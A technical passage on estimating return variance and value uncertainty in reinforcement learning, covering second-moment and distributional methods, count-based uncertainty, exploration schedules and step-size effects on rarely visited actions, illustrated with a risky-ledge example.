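The second row contains negative values because the value estimate rises faster than the estimate of the second moment. Without discounting, the first state has a value of 4. Once the value estimate is close to that, the method subtracts nearly 16 from a second moment that has barely started to rise. The same thing can happen on the ledge. With step sizes of 0.1 for the value and 0.01 for the second moment, an agent whose estimates start at 0 gets a variance of −33 after ten safe crossings.

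A negative variance has no standard deviation, so the agent can't compute a risk penalty from it. The simplest fix is to replace it with 0, but then the penalty disappears early in learning, when the agent has the least data. The direct method avoids this problem because its targets are never negative as long as V starts at 0 or above. Equal step sizes also help, but a designer may not be able to use them. When Sherstan and colleagues let an automatic procedure choose each step size separately, the second-moment estimates again varied more.

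In another experiment, they added random errors to the correct values of a small random problem and then froze the values. Over 120 runs of 80,000 steps each, the direct estimates tended to be too high. The second-moment estimates were closer to the truth on average but varied so much between runs that their mean squared error was larger. An agent meant to avoid hazards is probably better off with a steady overestimate. These results favour the direct method, but the problems are tiny, and the chain's normal rewards contain no rare large loss. The experiments therefore show how the methods cope with bootstrapping, but not how either would do on something like the ledge.

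The second-moment method has better theory when an agent has too many states for a table and must describe them by a few features. Tamar and colleagues proved convergence for estimates that are linear in such features, while the formal results for the direct method cover only tables. But with approximation, the estimated variance can again be negative. When they fitted Q with a straight line and M with a parabola in a chain of 30 states, the estimated variance was negative in the last two. They show how to prevent this with constraints, but warn that these can sometimes increase the error.

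### When the policy changes too

Convergence requires a fixed policy, but the agent learns about variance so that it can change how it acts. The return variance of the path is 118.75 if the agent always crosses the ledge, 12.1 if it crosses one time in ten, and 0 if it always takes the safe action. Each change of policy therefore changes the value being estimated. If the agent has averaged 1,000 walks at the highest variance and then switches permanently to the safe action, a step size of 1/n needs another 1,000 walks just to halve the old estimate. A constant step size adapts faster, but the estimate never settles.

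Finding a policy with low variance is also hard, even if all the estimates are right. Suppose a coin flip sends the agent to room A, where it always gets 0, or to room B, where it can choose between a certain 10 and a gamble that pays +5 or −5 with equal probability. Within room B, the certain 10 has no variance and the gamble has a variance of 25. But measured from before the coin flip, choosing the certain 10 gives a variance of 25 and choosing the gamble gives only 12.5. Ordinary reinforcement learning can improve a policy one state at a time, because a better value later never makes an earlier value worse. The same approach can fail for variance, because lowering the variance in a later state can raise it in an earlier one.

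Sangadi, Prashanth and Jagannathan (2024), in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of an Actor-Critic Algorithm for Mean-Variance Optimization*, cite a proof that finding the best average return subject to a limit on variance is NP-hard even when all probabilities are known. This means that no known efficient method solves every case. They analyze an algorithm with a less ambitious goal. Its critic estimates the mean and second moment of the return for the current policy. Its actor makes a small random change to the policy and compares the estimates for the two versions to see which direction looks better.

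For the critic, they prove that the mean squared error falls as 1/t after t updates, which they believe is the first such result for the variance of a discounted return. The actor's error bound falls much more slowly, as n^(−1/4) after n policy updates, so halving it takes 16 times as many updates. The actor is also only shown to approach a policy that small changes no longer improve, which may not be the best one.

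### How much data a return distribution takes

An agent can also learn the whole distribution of the return and calculate the variance from it, which is called distributional reinforcement learning. In its categorical form, the agent keeps a fixed grid of possible returns and learns a probability for each grid point. After each transition, it takes the return distribution of the next state-action pair, multiplies the returns by γ, adds the reward, and spreads the probability of each resulting return over the nearest grid points.

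A coarse grid adds variance that the actual returns don't have. With a grid point every 10, the safe action's certain return of 6 becomes a 40% chance of 0 and a 60% chance of 10, which has a variance of 24. A path that subtracts 1 from the return and then leads to the safe action gets a variance of 33, although its return is always 5. A finer grid reduces this error, and the theorems below require a fine enough grid.

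The usual measure of error in this literature is the 1-Wasserstein distance, the average distance one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Peng, Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *Statistical Efficiency of Distributional Temporal Difference Learning and Freedman's Inequality*, show that with rewards between 0 and 1, an agent gets within ε of the true distribution in every state after a number of transitions of about

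1 / (ε² μ_min (1 − γ)³)

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here μ_min is the share of the data that comes from the state the agent samples least. Their result assumes a simulator that supplies independent transitions. The same formula, with the same powers of ε and 1 − γ, describes how much data an agent needs to learn only the average return. As they report, Rowland and colleagues had reached this rate in 2024 with a method that builds a model from the data, and Peng and colleagues obtained it for categorical TD learning.

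A real agent produces its data in sequence, with each transition starting where the last one ended. For this case, Peng and colleagues proved the best rate only for a modified algorithm. Their bound for the plain version was larger by a factor of the mixing time, roughly the number of steps until the agent's position no longer depends on where it started. *A Sharp Finite-Iteration Theory for Asynchronous Categorical Distributional Temporal-Difference Learning* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) removes that factor from the main term of the plain algorithm's bound. The analysis uses a constant step size, so part of the error never goes away, and greater accuracy requires a smaller step size.

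Similar results exist for other ways of representing the distribution. For an agent that describes states by features, *A Finite Sample Analysis of Distributional TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) obtains rates that match those of ordinary TD learning, and *Accelerated Distributional Temporal Difference Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a faster algorithm. For the quantile-based estimates discussed in a later section, Cheng and Zhang (2026) prove errors of order 1/√n from n samples per pair in *Near Minimax Rates for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, but they assume rewards with a continuous density, so the result does not apply to the ledge.

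Learning a whole distribution takes no more data than learning an average, partly because the 1-Wasserstein distance gives little weight to rare hazards. An agent that has never fallen predicts that the ledge always returns 10. Correcting this means moving 5% of the probability by 50, so the prediction's distance from the truth is 2.5, exactly the error in the average. With outcomes rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, as in the theorems, the distance is 0.05. If falls happened once in 1,000 crossings, it would be 0.001, and a guarantee of ε = 0.01 would hold even if the agent gave falls zero probability and its variance estimate was wrong by 100%.

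The factor 1/μ_min means that the agent needs more steps when it rarely visits some state. If it spends one step in 1,000 in that state, each visit takes on the order of 1,000 steps. Kaya and Hashemi also prove matching lower bounds, which show that no estimator can avoid this factor in the worst case.

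## Can a visit count alone say how uncertain an action value is?

An agent needs the variance of its value estimate to judge whether it has tried an action often enough. For independent outcomes, this is the variance of the return divided by the visit count n. The count is easy to keep, and it gives the correct variance for an action that ends the episode if the agent knows the variance of the return. For other actions, the count can make an estimate seem far more or far less reliable than it is.

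### A constant divided by the count

O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2018), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, extended the rule to actions with long consequences. They measure uncertainty in the Bayesian way, as the variance of the action value under the agent's current beliefs about rewards and transitions. The uncertainty Bellman equation bounds this variance with a recursion:

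u(s, a) = ν(s, a) + E[u(s′, a′)]

Here ν is the local uncertainty, which comes from what the agent doesn't know about the immediate reward and the next state. The expectation is taken over the agent's policy and its current beliefs about where the action leads. Uncertainty about a distant state therefore passes back to earlier actions, just as values do. With discounting, the expectation is multiplied by γ².

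The visit count enters through ν. Suppose that the rewards and the agent's prior over their means are Gaussian, and that its prior over transitions is a Dirichlet distribution, which works like a tally of where the action has led. Then

ν(s, a) ≤ (σᵣ² + Q_max² |S|) / n

where σᵣ² is the variance of the reward, |S| is the number of states the action can lead to, and Q_max is the largest size an action value could have. The proof that u is an upper bound also requires a fixed policy, mean rewards in a known range, and episodes in which no state occurs twice. A designer can always meet the last requirement in episodes of limited length by treating the same place at different time steps as different states. But this also splits the visits to that place among several smaller counts.

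The count determines how fast the uncertainty declines, but its initial size depends on the numerator, which has to come from somewhere else. This makes the rule circular. If the agent estimates the variance from the same n outcomes and has never fallen, it gets 0, which implies no uncertainty about the ledge's value. The known range of outcomes limits the standard error after ten crossings to 7.9, but that limit is the same for the safe action. The agent could learn the return variance by bootstrapping, as in the previous section, but that takes visits too.

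The constant in the bound above is also very loose. In the previous section's two-step version of the ledge, stepping out can lead to either of two states. Rewards have a magnitude of up to 40, so Q_max over two steps is 80 and the bound on the variance is 12,800/n. The true variance of the estimate is 118.75/n. After 100 crossings, the bound gives a standard error of 11.3, while the true one is 1.1, so the bound can't help an agent choose between values of 7.5 and 6.

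In their experiments, O'Donoghue and colleagues replaced the unknown numerator with a constant β², which they chose by trying several values. The result still shows which actions are less familiar, but it no longer measures a value's likely error in units of return.

Even so, the recursion fixes a common mistake in how agents combine counts over several steps. Suppose one action ends the episode with a reward of variance 1, while another starts a chain of ten rewards, each with variance 0.1. After 100 tries of each, both value estimates have a variance of 0.01, or a standard error of 0.1. Adding the variances along the chain gives this answer. But many exploration methods add a bonus at each step proportional to that step's standard error, and over the chain these standard errors add up to 0.32. The agent would have to try the chain ten times as often as the single action to make the two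 bonuses equal. O'Donoghue and colleagues simulated this problem 500 times, with the single action better on average. The agent that added variances soon preferred it, while the agent with step-by-step bonuses took far longer.

### Uncertainty inherited from later states

The value of an early action can be uncertain even when its visit count is high, if the agent has little experience of what comes after it. Suppose a path always gives a reward of −1 and leads to the ledge. An agent has walked the path 1,000 times but crossed the ledge only ten times, turning back on the other 990 walks. It estimates the value of walking and then crossing as −1 plus its estimate for the ledge. The variance of this estimate is 118.75/10, or about 11.9, however often the agent walks the path. Dividing 118.75 by the path's count of 1,000 instead gives about 0.12, which is a hundred times too small.

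Yue, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Variance Estimation for Q-Function Estimators in Finite-Horizon MDP Tree Search*, derive a formula for such cases. In tree search, the agent uses a simulator to try out sequences of actions before it acts. Let an action lead to state i with probability pᵢ, and let the reward on the way there have mean αᵢ and variance τᵢ². If V̂ᵢ is the estimated value of state i, then after n tries, without discounting,

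Var(Q̂) = Σ pᵢ² Var(V̂ᵢ) + (1/n) [Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) Var(V̂ᵢ) + Σ pᵢτᵢ² + Σ pᵢ(αᵢ + E[V̂ᵢ] − E[Q̂])²]

The sum in front of the bracket is the uncertainty that the action inherits from later states. More tries of the action don't reduce it. The bracket contains everything that does shrink with n:

- Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) Var(V̂ᵢ) arises because the agent has reached each state a little more or less often than the true probabilities imply. It soon becomes negligible if the later values are also becoming more precise.
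- Σ pᵢτᵢ² comes from random rewards.
- Σ pᵢ(αᵢ + E[V̂ᵢ] − E[Q̂])² comes from the differences in value between the states the action can lead to.

To put numbers on this, let the path lead to the ledge with probability 0.8 and to safe ground, worth exactly 6, with probability 0.2. The agent has crossed the ledge 25 times, so its estimate for the ledge has a variance of 4.75. The inherited part is 0.8² × 4.75 = 3.04, and the bracket adds up to 0.76 + 0 + 0.36 = 1.12. The usual formula takes the sample variance of the n targets, each a reward plus the estimated value of the next state, and divides it by n:

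| Tries of the path | True variance of its estimated value | Usual formula, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.15 | 0.112 |
| 100 | 3.05 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 3.04 | 0.001 |

The usual formula fails because all the targets that pass through the ledge contain the same estimate. If this estimate is too high, it raises all of those targets equally, so the error doesn't show up as scatter. As n grows, the formula's value tends to 0 while the true variance tends to 3.04.

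The problem remains when the agent crosses the ledge every time it gets there. Both variances then go to 0, but the true variance is 95.36/n and the usual formula gives about 0.36/n, so the estimated standard error is 16 times too small. Monte Carlo estimation avoids this error because complete returns include the falls.

Neural networks can lose uncertainty in the same way. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, consider a network that predicts a value as a distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and trains on an uncertain target with mean μ_Y and variance σ_Y². If the training treats prediction and target as independent, the expected squared error is

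(μ − μ_Y)² + σ² + σ_Y²

This is smallest when σ = 0. The network therefore becomes certain of the earlier value, however uncertain the later one is.

Yue and colleagues correct the usual formula by adding the missing part:

corrected variance = usual formula + Σ p̂ᵢ² × (estimated variance of V̂ᵢ)

Here p̂ᵢ is the observed share of tries that led to state i. The agent takes the variance of a state's value to be the corrected variance of the action that currently looks best there, starting from 0 at the end of the episode and working backwards. For the path, this adds about 3.04 if the agent has the right variance for the ledge. But 28% of agents cross 25 times without a fall, so they estimate the ledge's variance as 0. For them the correction adds nothing, because it only carries back uncertainty that the agent has measured in later states.

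The corrected estimate is consistent if the estimated values of the later states converge, their variances go to 0, and the errors in their estimated variances go to 0 even when multiplied by n. The last condition is hard to meet. If an action always leads to one state with m visits, the error in that state's estimated variance typically shrinks as m^(−3/2), so m has to grow faster than n^(2/3). For an action tried a million times, n^(2/3) is 10,000 visits to the next state. Yue and colleagues caution that in a deep tree the errors could build up and bias the result at the root.

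The formula also assumes that the agent decides how much to sample later states without using its current samples. In practice, tree search uses early results to choose where to sample next, so the formula is only approximate there.

### Old targets in a running average

Bootstrapping can also leave outdated estimates in the action value itself. Yue and colleagues give the example of an action whose first four rewards are −1, 2, 2 and 1, an average of 1. It always leads to a state with an estimated value of 2, so the action's value is 3. On the fifth try, the action gives a reward of 3. The agent then gets 5.5 in the next state, which raises that state's value from 2 to 2.5.

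An agent that keeps only a running average adds the new target of 3 + 2.5 and gets (4 × 3 + 5.5)/5 = 3.5. But the average reward is now 1.4 and the next state is worth 2.5, so the right estimate is 3.9. The running average is too low because the four earlier targets still contain the next state's old value of 2. The same effect slowed learning with a step size of 1/n in the previous section.

The remedy is to store rewards separately from the values of next states. For each state that an action can lead to, the agent keeps the average reward, the reward variance and a count. It adds the current value of the next state only when it needs the total. This gives the same numbers as recomputing from the full history. The computation per action depends on the number of possible next states instead of the number of past tries.

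Yue and colleagues tested the corrected variance and the separate storage together. In an inventory problem, the agent decides how many units to order before it knows the demand, and pays for unsold stock and lost sales. With three periods, the improved version of one search method picked the best first order in 80% of runs after 5,000 simulated paths, while the older version needed 18,000. In a ten-period problem with ordering costs and sales revenue, only the improved version of this method did so in more than half of runs within the available budget. The changes also helped in a simplified model of kidney exchange, where the agent decides which patients with incompatible donors to match now and which to keep waiting.

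These results show that better bookkeeping improves choices, but they don't isolate the effect of the corrected variance, because the older version also used stale averages. Yue and colleagues measured errors only in the local part of the variance, because the full variance changes continually as the tree grows. They therefore didn't directly test the inherited part, which is the main point of their theory.

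### Borrowing data from familiar states

The local count can also make an action's value seem more uncertain than it is. Suppose that an agent has crossed the ledge 1,000 times and then discovers a new path to it. After the agent walks the path once, the path's count is 1, and a single return from there has a variance of 118.75. But if the path always gives a reward of −1 and leads to the ledge, a bootstrapped estimate of its value uses all 1,000 crossings, as in the previous section, and has a variance of only 0.12.

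Pan and Schölkopf (2026), in *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction*, analyze this pooling of experience. In their setting, the agent learns in rounds, each time sampling n short trajectories from every state and then updating all the values at once. They prove that after many rounds, the variance of a TD estimate is no larger than that of a Monte Carlo estimate from n complete returns. TD has lower variance when the trajectories end in different states whose values have partly independent errors, because averaging cancels some of those errors. This advantage disappears if all the trajectories end in the same state.

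A loop of eight states with n = 8 illustrates both cases. When the agent always moved on to the next state, TD had about the same error as Monte Carlo. Giving each step a 25% chance of leaving the agent where it was didn't change the variance of the Monte Carlo estimate, but it reduced the variance of TD, because trajectories from the same state now ended in different places.

The new path benefits, even though it has only one successor, because it has one visit while the ledge has 1,000. Their theorem doesn't cover this imbalance because they sample every state equally often. They also leave open how far their results hold for an agent that collects its data in one continuous sequence.

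Such borrowing can miss hazards. The 1,000 crossings reduce the uncertainty about what happens after the agent reaches the ledge, but not about where else the path might lead. If the path gives way once in twenty walks, an agent that has walked it once will probably not know, and its estimate for the path will look as precise as its estimate for the ledge.

### Why earlier recursions overstate the uncertainty

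Errors in the values of different states partly cancel, and the uncertainty Bellman equation does not account for this. It weights the variance of each later state by the probability pᵢ of getting there, whereas the formula of Yue and colleagues uses pᵢ². Suppose an action leads with equal probability to one of two separate ledges, and the agent has crossed each 25 times. Each ledge's estimated value has a variance of 4.75. The action's value is the average of the two, so its variance is 0.25 × 4.75 + 0.25 × 4.75, or about 2.4. The uncertainty Bellman equation gives at least 0.5 × 4.75 + 0.5 × 4.75 = 4.75, twice as much. With ten equally likely ledges, its estimate would be at least ten times too high.

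Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, derive a recursion that gives the exact variance. They start from a tighter bound by Zhou and colleagues (2020) and subtract a correction from the local uncertainty at each step. The correction is the average amount by which the agent's uncertainty about later values increases their spread across the possible next states. It is zero when the agent knows the later values, or when neither the environment nor the policy is random.

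For the two ledges, the correction is about 2.4. If the agent already knows the transition probabilities and the two ledges have the same expected value, it has no other local uncertainty, so the corrected local term is −2.4. Adding this to the 4.75 from the later states gives the right answer. The local term can be negative because it removes what the average over later states counts twice. Luis and colleagues give a small example that also has a negative local term, −0.6 in the first state. The exact variance is 15.7, while the 2020 bound gives 21.3, which is 36% too high.

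The exact recursion also assumes that no state occurs twice in an episode, and that what the agent learns about one state-action pair does not change its beliefs about the transitions of another. The second assumption holds for a table with separate entries, but not for a neural network, which generalizes from one state to others. When the assumptions fail, the total can become negative, so Luis and colleagues usually replace negative local terms with 0. This gives a result between the exact variance and the older bound.

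Agents that explored using this estimate lost less reward than agents that used the 2020 bound, both in Deep Sea grids and in a building of seven connected rooms. The rooms test the theory harder because the agent can return to the same place within an episode. But lost reward measures only how well an agent explored, so it is weak evidence of whether the agent's variances were right.

The harm from overestimating uncertainty depends on how the agent uses the estimate. *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023), an extended version of the work, uses one parameter either to favour actions with uncertain values or to avoid them. If the variances are too high, an agent that avoids uncertainty will be more cautious than necessary, while an exploring agent will return to places where it has little left to learn, some of which may be dangerous.

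### Counting when states hardly ever recur

Exact counts are useful only if the agent returns to the same states. A robot with a camera may never receive the same image twice, so its counts remain at 0 or 1. Designers of such agents replace the count with a measure of how familiar a state is.

A pseudo-count, an idea from Bellemare and colleagues in 2016, comes from a model that assigns a probability to each state the agent might see. The agent compares the probability ρ of a state before the model trains on it with the probability ρ′ after one more observation:

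pseudo-count = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If the model records the share of past observations in each state, this formula returns the actual count. If a single observation raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.03, the pseudo-count is 1.94, so the state is about as familiar as one visited twice. A model that generalizes can also give a positive pseudo-count to an image that has never appeared before, because similar images have.

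A simpler method is hashing, in which the agent converts each state into a short code that similar states tend to share, and counts how often each code occurs. The count is less informative when states with the same code are not really alike. For example, if a cracked ledge and a sound one share a code, safe crossings of the sound ledge also raise the cracked ledge's count.

Random network distillation uses prediction error instead of a visit count. It trains one neural network to reproduce the output of another, whose random weights never change, on the states the agent visits. The trained network's errors are therefore usually large on unfamiliar states. The error tends to fall with training, but not necessarily as 1/n, and it doesn't depend on how variable the returns are.

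The linear inverse count is more closely tied to the value estimate. Suppose that the agent describes each state by a list of features φ and estimates the value of an action as a weighted sum of them. Let Φ be the matrix whose rows are the features of all the states in which it has taken the action. If the agent fits the weights by least squares to independent targets with variance 1, the variance of its estimate for a state with features φ is

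φᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ

With a separate feature for each state, this quantity is exactly 1/n. With shared features, it is an effective inverse count that also takes visits to similar states into account. In both cases, if the variance of the targets isn't 1, the agent has to multiply the quantity by that variance. O'Donoghue and colleagues multiply by β² instead.

Suppose an agent assumes that the value of crossing a ledge is proportional to its length, and has crossed a one-metre ledge 100 times. Then ΦᵀΦ = 100, and the inverse count for a three-metre ledge is 9/100. The agent treats the longer ledge as if it had crossed it about 11 times, although it has never crossed it. This is correct if the value really is proportional to length, but if ledges longer than two metres tend to collapse, the agent is more certain of the value than its experience justifies.

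The same example illustrates an objection to pseudo-counts by Osband and colleagues. They consider a problem in which the expected reward is a weighted sum of an action's features, and find that the real uncertainty about that reward doesn't match the bonus from a model of how often the agent has tried each action. With the ledges, a model fitted only to lengths of one metre may treat lengths of 0 and 2 metres as equally unfamiliar and give both the same bonus. But if value is proportional to length, the value at length 0 is certainly 0, while the estimate at 2 metres has an inverse count of 4/100. The bonus encourages the agent to try both lengths, though it can learn only from the 2-metre one.

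Osband and colleagues acknowledge that pseudo-counts can work well when the model's idea of similarity suits the task, but they object that the model doesn't learn this similarity from the task. The linear inverse count avoids this problem when the agent uses the right features. O'Donoghue and colleagues take these from the last layer before the output of a neural network that learns action values. They expect such a network to filter out irrelevant background changes and represent small details that matter, such as the ball in a video game. This is also a weakness for hazards, because a network trained without any falls has not had to learn to represent a crack in the ledge. Cracked and sound ledges may then have almost the same features and share one high effective count.

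O'Donoghue and colleagues tried this method on 57 Atari games, although they acknowledge that several assumptions of their theory fail there. The median score was 95% of a human expert's when they passed uncertainty back one step at a time, and 126% when they passed it back over 150 steps. An otherwise standard agent reached 79%. A third agent, which received the square root of the inverse count as an extra reward, reached 77%, but it also explored at random, which may explain part of the gap. These scores are evidence that the recursion is useful for guiding exploration, but they don't show that it measures error accurately.

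A more basic test is whether a measure of uncertainty shrinks when the agent gets more data. Some researchers use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a neural network, and treat the resulting variation in the network's predictions as uncertainty. This measure can fail the test. Osband and colleagues prove that with a fixed dropout rate, the variation stays the same if every observation in the data is repeated many times, so it can be as large after a thousand identical visits as after one.

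The method in *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* did better in the 30 × 30 grid, where its predicted standard deviation roughly decreased with the actual number of visits. It calculates how strongly the data constrain each weight of the network and derives a distribution over all the weights, whose variance shrinks as one over the total number of steps. Its uncertainty differs between states because familiar states constrain the weights relevant to them more tightly. But the tested version assumes the same return variance in every state, so the comparison with visits tests only the rule's dependence on visit count, not on return variance. After trying the ledge and the safe action equally often, such an agent cannot account for its estimate for the ledge being much less reliable.

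## Why may rarely visited actions never get a stable estimate?

The convergence results in the earlier sections assume that the agent keeps trying every action forever. In practice, the agent soon has a reason to stop trying actions that look inferior, because it gives up reward each time it tries one. Whether its estimate for such an action settles then depends on how often the agent returns to it and how much each visit changes the estimate.

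### When visits run out

Many agents return to neglected actions only by chance. A common rule is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent chooses at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest score. Designers often reduce ε over time so that the agent explores a lot at first and later uses what it has learned.

Suppose there are two actions, the agent always prefers the same one, and ε = 1/t at step t. Half of the random choices go to the neglected action, so the expected number of visits to it in T steps is

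½(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T) ≈ ½(ln T + 0.58)

The same calculation works for other schedules:

| Exploration rate ε | Visits in 1,000 steps | Visits in a million steps | Visits in a trillion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 50,000 | 50 billion |
| 1/t | 3.7 | 7.2 | 14.1 |
| 1/t² | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

With ε = 1/t, the number of visits grows without limit, so the agent meets the formal condition for convergence. But an agent needs 59 crossings of the ledge for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, which would take about 10⁵¹ steps at this rate. With ε = 1/t², the agent tries the action less than once on average, however long it runs, and 36% of agents never try it, so their estimate stays fixed at the starting guess.

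States that the agent can reach only through several unlikely actions get even fewer visits. Suppose the agent reaches a state only if it takes the neglected action twice in a row, and ε = 1/t throughout episode t. The probability of this is 1/(4t²), so the expected number of visits over all episodes is 0.41. The agent may therefore never see what follows the second neglected action, even though it tries the first infinitely often.

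A designer can avoid this by making ε depend on how often the agent has visited the current state. Even then, in a million episodes the agent makes the first unlikely choice about seven times and the second about once. A constant ε of 0.1 also helps little at greater depth, because the agent makes five unlikely choices in a row once in 3.2 million episodes. Chen, Sidor and colleagues (2017) warn in *UCB Exploration via Q-Ensembles* that such random exploration can make learning prohibitively slow.

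Their warning concerns Q-learning, a form of TD learning with the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the actions available in the next state. This lets the agent learn the values of the best policy while it follows another. In *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning*, Szepesvari (1997) describes infinitely many visits to every state-action pair as a "rather mild condition" for convergence. His theorem on the speed of convergence requires the stronger condition that every pair keeps a fixed positive probability. He acknowledges that an agent whose actions become optimal over time breaks this condition, because its long-run behaviour excludes every pair with an inferior action, but he expects a similar proof to give the same rates in that case.

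More recent work allows the policy to change during learning. In *A Minimal-assumption Analysis Of Q-learning With Time-varying Policies*, Nanda and Chen (2025) prove that the number of samples needed for an average error of ξ grows as 1/ξ², as it does when a fixed policy collects the data, but their bound depends more heavily on how well the agent explores.

### Step sizes that are too small or too large

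If the agent uses a constant step size α and an action ends the episode, we can write out its estimate after n visits in full:

Q̂ = (1 − α)ⁿ Q₀ + α[Gₙ + (1 − α)Gₙ₋₁ + (1 − α)²Gₙ₋₂ + …]

After n visits with a constant step size α, the starting guess Q₀ still has a weight of (1 − α)ⁿ in the estimate. This weight is 0.59 after five visits when α = 0.1, and 0.90 after 100 visits when α = 0.001.

A larger step size removes the guess faster but leaves permanent noise. For independent returns, we get the variance of Q̂ by squaring the weights and adding them up. After many visits, the sum is

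α²[1 + (1 − α)² + (1 − α)⁴ + …] = α/(2 − α)

so the variance of the estimate doesn't shrink to 0 with more visits. From a fixed starting guess, it rises towards α/(2 − α) times the return variance. On the original ledge, where a fall occurs 5% of the time, the two effects compare as follows:

| Step size | Visits until the guess has a weight of 1% | Permanent standard deviation of the estimated value |
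|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 459 | 0.77 |
| 0.001 | 4,603 | 0.24 |

The ledge and the safe action differ by 1.5 on average, so with α = 0.1 the noise alone can reverse their order at any time. With α = 0.001 the noise is too small to do this, but the agent learns very slowly. If its variance estimate starts at 0, the estimate averages only 11 after 100 visits to the ledge, even if the agent has the right action value. This gives a risk penalty of 1.7 instead of the correct 5.4.

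One way around this trade-off is to start with a large step size and reduce it. The result depends heavily on whether the step size is based on the total number of steps or on visits to the pair itself. Suppose it is 1/t, where t counts all of the agent's steps, and the agent tries a certain pair once every 1,000 steps. After 1,000 visits to that pair, the starting guess still has a weight of 0.99 in the estimate. The estimate converges in theory, because the pair's step sizes sum to infinity, but halving the weight of the guess takes more than 10³⁰⁰ steps.

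Even this theoretical convergence fails if the visits also become rarer. When ε and the step size both equal 1/t, the agent tries the neglected action infinitely often, but the step sizes at those visits sum to only 0.82 on average. On average, about 36% of the starting guess therefore remains in the estimate forever.

*Smoothed Q-learning* (Barber, 2023) used a step size of 0.1/(1 + 0.001t) in a demonstration with ten state-action pairs, few enough for an agent to try them all early. In a larger problem, an agent might first try some pair at step 100,000. If t counts every step, the step size would be about 0.001, and it would take thousands of visits to remove the initial guess from that pair's estimate.

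The same difficulty affects a newer schedule that reduces the step size linearly to zero over the planned length of training. *Sharp asymptotic theory for Q-learning with LDTZ learning rate and its generalization* presents it as a remedy for the persistent bias of constant step sizes and the slow convergence of schedules that decay as a power of t. But a state-action pair that the agent first tries after 99% of training gets at most 1% of the initial step size.

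If the step size depends on a state-action pair's own visit count, a late first visit has as much effect as an early one. Szepesvari uses 1/n, where n is that count, so the first visit replaces the initial guess. In *Non-Asymptotic Guarantees for Average-Reward Q-Learning with Adaptive Stepsizes*, Chen (2025) describes adaptive step sizes as "local clocks" for each pair and proves that, for agents that maximize their average reward per step, the mean squared error falls roughly as 1/k after k updates.

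A step size can shrink too fast even when it depends only on an action's own visit count, n. Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Learning Rates for Q-learning*, prove that with a step size of 1/n, learning time can grow exponentially in 1/(1 − γ). With 1/n^ω, for any ω between 1/2 and 1, it grows only polynomially. Consider the loop from the earlier section on bootstrapping, where one action always gives a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99. Starting from 0, an agent with a step size of 1/n needs about 10³⁰ visits to get halfway to the true value of 100. With 1/n^0.8, it needs about 700,000, which is still far more than a rarely visited action is likely to get.

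### Learning speed depends on the least-visited pair

Theorems on Q-learning make the cost of uneven visits explicit. Szepesvari assumes that the agent draws pairs independently from a fixed distribution. He defines R as the probability of the rarest pair divided by that of the most common one. When R(1 − γ) is below 1/2, the error eventually shrinks at least as fast as

1/t^(R(1 − γ))

With γ = 0.9 and equally common pairs, the bound shrinks as 1/t^0.1, so halving it takes about 1,000 times as many steps. If the rarest pair is ten times less common than the most common one, the bound shrinks as 1/t^0.01, and halving it takes about 10³⁰ times as many steps. These figures are so extreme partly because the step size is 1/n. They are also upper bounds, although Szepesvari reports computer experiments suggesting that a slightly more complicated definition of R would make the bound tight.

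With a suitable constant step size, the dependence is milder. Li, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning*, analyze an agent that follows a fixed policy and updates one pair per step. To get every action value within ε of the truth (ε is now the allowed error), it needs at most about

1/(μ_min(1 − γ)⁵ε²) + t_mix/(μ_min(1 − γ))

steps, leaving out logarithmic factors. Here μ_min is the long-run share of steps that the agent spends on its least-visited pair, and t_mix is the mixing time. The second term is a starting cost, which becomes unimportant when ε is small.

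Suppose there are 20 state-action pairs. If the agent visits them equally often, 1/μ_min is 20. If it visits one of them only once in 100,000 steps, 1/μ_min is 100,000 and the bound is 5,000 times larger, even though the agent visits the other 19 pairs about as often as before.

Better analysis and better algorithms have reduced other factors in the bound on the number of samples needed. The best earlier bound, by Qu and Wierman, contained 1/μ_min², which is ten billion in this example. Li and colleagues also modify the algorithm to reduce noise in its updates, which replaces (1 − γ)⁵ with (1 − γ)³ but leaves the factor 1/μ_min unchanged. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a later bound for ordinary Q-learning, with (1 − γ)⁴. Its main term is the same as for an agent with a simulator that updates all pairs at once, except that 1/μ_min replaces the number of pairs.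 *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (2021) describes μ_min as measuring the "information bottleneck" that the least-visited pair creates.

If the agent's policy excludes an action, μ_min is 0 and the bound is infinite, so the theorem gives no guarantee for any state-action pair, even those with many visits. *The Efficacy of Pessimism in Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2022) points out that such exclusions are common in data from policies that rule out clearly inferior actions.

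These bounds are stricter than most agents need, because they require accuracy for every pair. An agent can choose well without a good estimate for an action that is much worse than the alternatives. This is less reassuring for hazards, because the agent can't tell whether a rarely tried action is worse until it has a reasonable estimate of that action's value.

The 2020 guarantee also requires a constant step size of at most about one in a million when γ = 0.9, values range from 0 to 10, and the allowed error is 0.1. At that step size, the starting guess would still have 88% of the weight in the estimate after 100,000 visits to a state-action pair. With a larger step size, the agent learns faster from few visits, but the theorem no longer guarantees the final accuracy.

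A variance estimate uses the same visits as an action-value estimate, and for a rare hazard it needs more of them. On the original ledge, estimating the variance with an error of 10% requires about 1,700 crossings. If the agent crosses once in 100,000 steps, that takes 170 million steps.

### How one early fall can end learning

So far, we have assumed that the agent's preference between actions is fixed. Usually this preference depends on the estimates, so a bad estimate can keep the agent from collecting the data that would correct it.

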